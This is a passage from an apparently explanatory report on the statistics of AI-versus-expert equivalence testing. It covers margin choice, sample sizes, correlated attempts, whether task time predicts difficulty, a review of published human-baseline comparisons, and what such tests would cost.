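Researchers can also base the margin on how much experts differ from one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) does this for software that detects seizures in newborns. Omar and colleagues use a similar idea, by default letting disagreement rise by at most 10%. A margin like this suits work on which competent people differ, but it gets more lenient the more the experts disagree. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only where human agreement is clearly above chance.

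The choice of margin can determine whether a model passes. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with people in an experiment about affordable housing and fixed its margin at 0.20 points on a scale of support. One model passed. None would have passed with a margin of 0.10, and two would have with 0.25. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can therefore often choose the conclusion. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* avoids a single threshold by reporting the narrowest margin that its data support, which lets readers apply their own standard.

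### How many tasks are enough?

The simplest calculation concerns a model that never fails. If its true failure rate is f, its chance of passing n independent tasks in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

METR's suite has 66 very short questions, and for that number of tasks this gives 4.4%. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a model must complete about 300 tasks with no failures, or about 470 with one.

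*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a model answered all 77 questions correctly on an official American law school entrance test. By the same formula, its failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3.8%. The paper tested for equivalence within 2 points on 1,037 questions, but 77 questions were too few to test such a narrow margin.

Comparing two sides takes more data, because both results are uncertain. Let p be the experts' true success rate, q the model's and m the margin. The number of attempts needed on each side is about

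n = 6.18 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (m − p + q)²

The 6.18 comes from two choices. A model whose shortfall equals the margin should have only a 5% chance of passing the test, and a model with success rate q should have an 80% chance. If the experts succeed 95% of the time, the formula gives:

| Model's true success rate | Attempts per side, 5-point margin | Attempts per side, 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|
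| 97% | 97 | 296 |
| 95% | 235 | about 1,470 |
| 93% | about 770 | No number is enough |

Showing that a model is good enough takes fairly few tasks if it is slightly better than the experts, but many more if it is slightly worse, even when its shortfall is well within the allowed margin.

These numbers apply when the two sides' results are unrelated. Fewer tasks are enough if both sides attempt the same ones and tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if both sides succeed on 95% of tasks, and half of each side's failures are on tasks the other side also fails, about 124 tasks would be enough for a 5-point margin.

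Running the model again on the same tasks is a poor substitute for new ones, because it usually gets the same result. If r is the correlation between attempts at the same task, k attempts at each of n tasks are worth about

nk / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent attempts. With 50 tasks, six attempts at each and a correlation of 0.7, the 300 attempts are worth 67. Even unlimited reruns would be worth only 71. For the same reason, one of the statistical models that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data gives less weight to each attempt when a model has tried a task many times.

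Using the same experts repeatedly causes a similar problem, because some people are better than others. If 12 experts do 20 tasks each and the correlation between results from the same expert is only 0.1, their 240 attempts provide about as much information as 83 independent attempts. If 60 experts did four tasks each, the 240 attempts would provide as much as about 185 independent ones.

### Checking whether time is a usable scale

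The result of such a test applies directly to the tasks sampled. Whether it also applies to "10-minute tasks" in general depends on how well human time predicts difficulty for models in that kind of work. Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for checking this on any new set of tasks.

One plot shows each task as a point, with its human time on the horizontal axis and its difficulty for AI, estimated from many models' results, on the vertical axis. A curve shows the average difficulty at each human time. If the curve rises steeply and the points stay close to it, human time is a good guide to difficulty. A dashed line shows the slope at which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. If the curve is flatter than that line, human time is a weak guide.

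The other plot has a line for each of several task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing the success rates of successive models on tasks of that length. When the lines are far apart, length separates easy tasks from hard ones. In METR's data, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost meet, so a result on 10-minute tasks there isn't really specific to that length.

Both plots need results from several models on tasks of different lengths, so a test of only 10-minute tasks can't produce them. Researchers would have to add shorter and longer tasks. The plots also can't show whether the tasks represent real work or whether the human times are accurate, which Nguyen and Fithian assume.

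### How published comparisons measure up

Many benchmarks never get as far as a comparison. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% compared models with a human baseline and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Their review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that AI companies published on their own. Three later studies were more careful, each in a different way:

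| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Jaffe and Sherburn | *GAIN* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Arguing for policies that the debaters chose by vote | Eight secret research problems | 1,200 scenarios about whether to follow a rule |
| People | Champion debaters and professional canvassers | 24 researchers with directly relevant experience | Online workers with job experience |
| Conditions | Same length of chat, with the AI's typing limited in one version | Same computing, time limit and coding model | Same instructions, different answer format |
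| Outcome | Change in participants' opinions | Score on each problem | Choices, compared with those of seven people per scenario |

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to running a fair test of a short task. The debaters chose the policies instead of getting a random sample, but this probably helped the human side. At full speed, the AI won by so much that the comparison needed no margin.

Jaffe and Sherburn's study is strong on expertise and equal conditions. The experts wrote a short literature review before they saw their problem in detail. But the study used only eight problems, and its human score was the best attempt rather than a typical one. The lower end of Claude Fable 5.1's interval was 0.76 times the experts' efficiency, so the model would have passed a test that required at least 0.75 times their efficiency, but not one that required 0.9.

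*GAIN* has the largest set of human decisions, with 8,400, and mixed in dummy scenarios to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Its participants were not experts, so it can't show that a model matches experts.

None of the three had experts grade finished work without knowing its source. METR's study with software maintainers did, but the people whose fixes the maintainers reviewed had not worked under the same conditions as the models.

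### What it would cost

Experts' time is cheap when the tasks are short. At an assumed $100 an hour, 235 ten-minute attempts would cost about $3,900. Grading would cost more, about $5,500 at the same rate, if two graders each spent three and a half minutes on each of the 470 pieces of work, as METR's maintainers did on average. An expert's attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's study cost $9,123, so 235 of those would cost over $2 million.

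A stricter margin makes even short tasks expensive to test. The experts and graders together would cost about $59,000 at a margin of 2 points and about $235,000 at 1 point, instead of $9,400.

Preparing the tasks would probably cost more than either. If a specialist needs half a day to select, check and package each task, preparing 235 tasks would cost about $94,000. Researchers can reuse the tasks and the experts' work for later models as long as both stay private, but new graders would need to see the experts' work mixed with the new model's.
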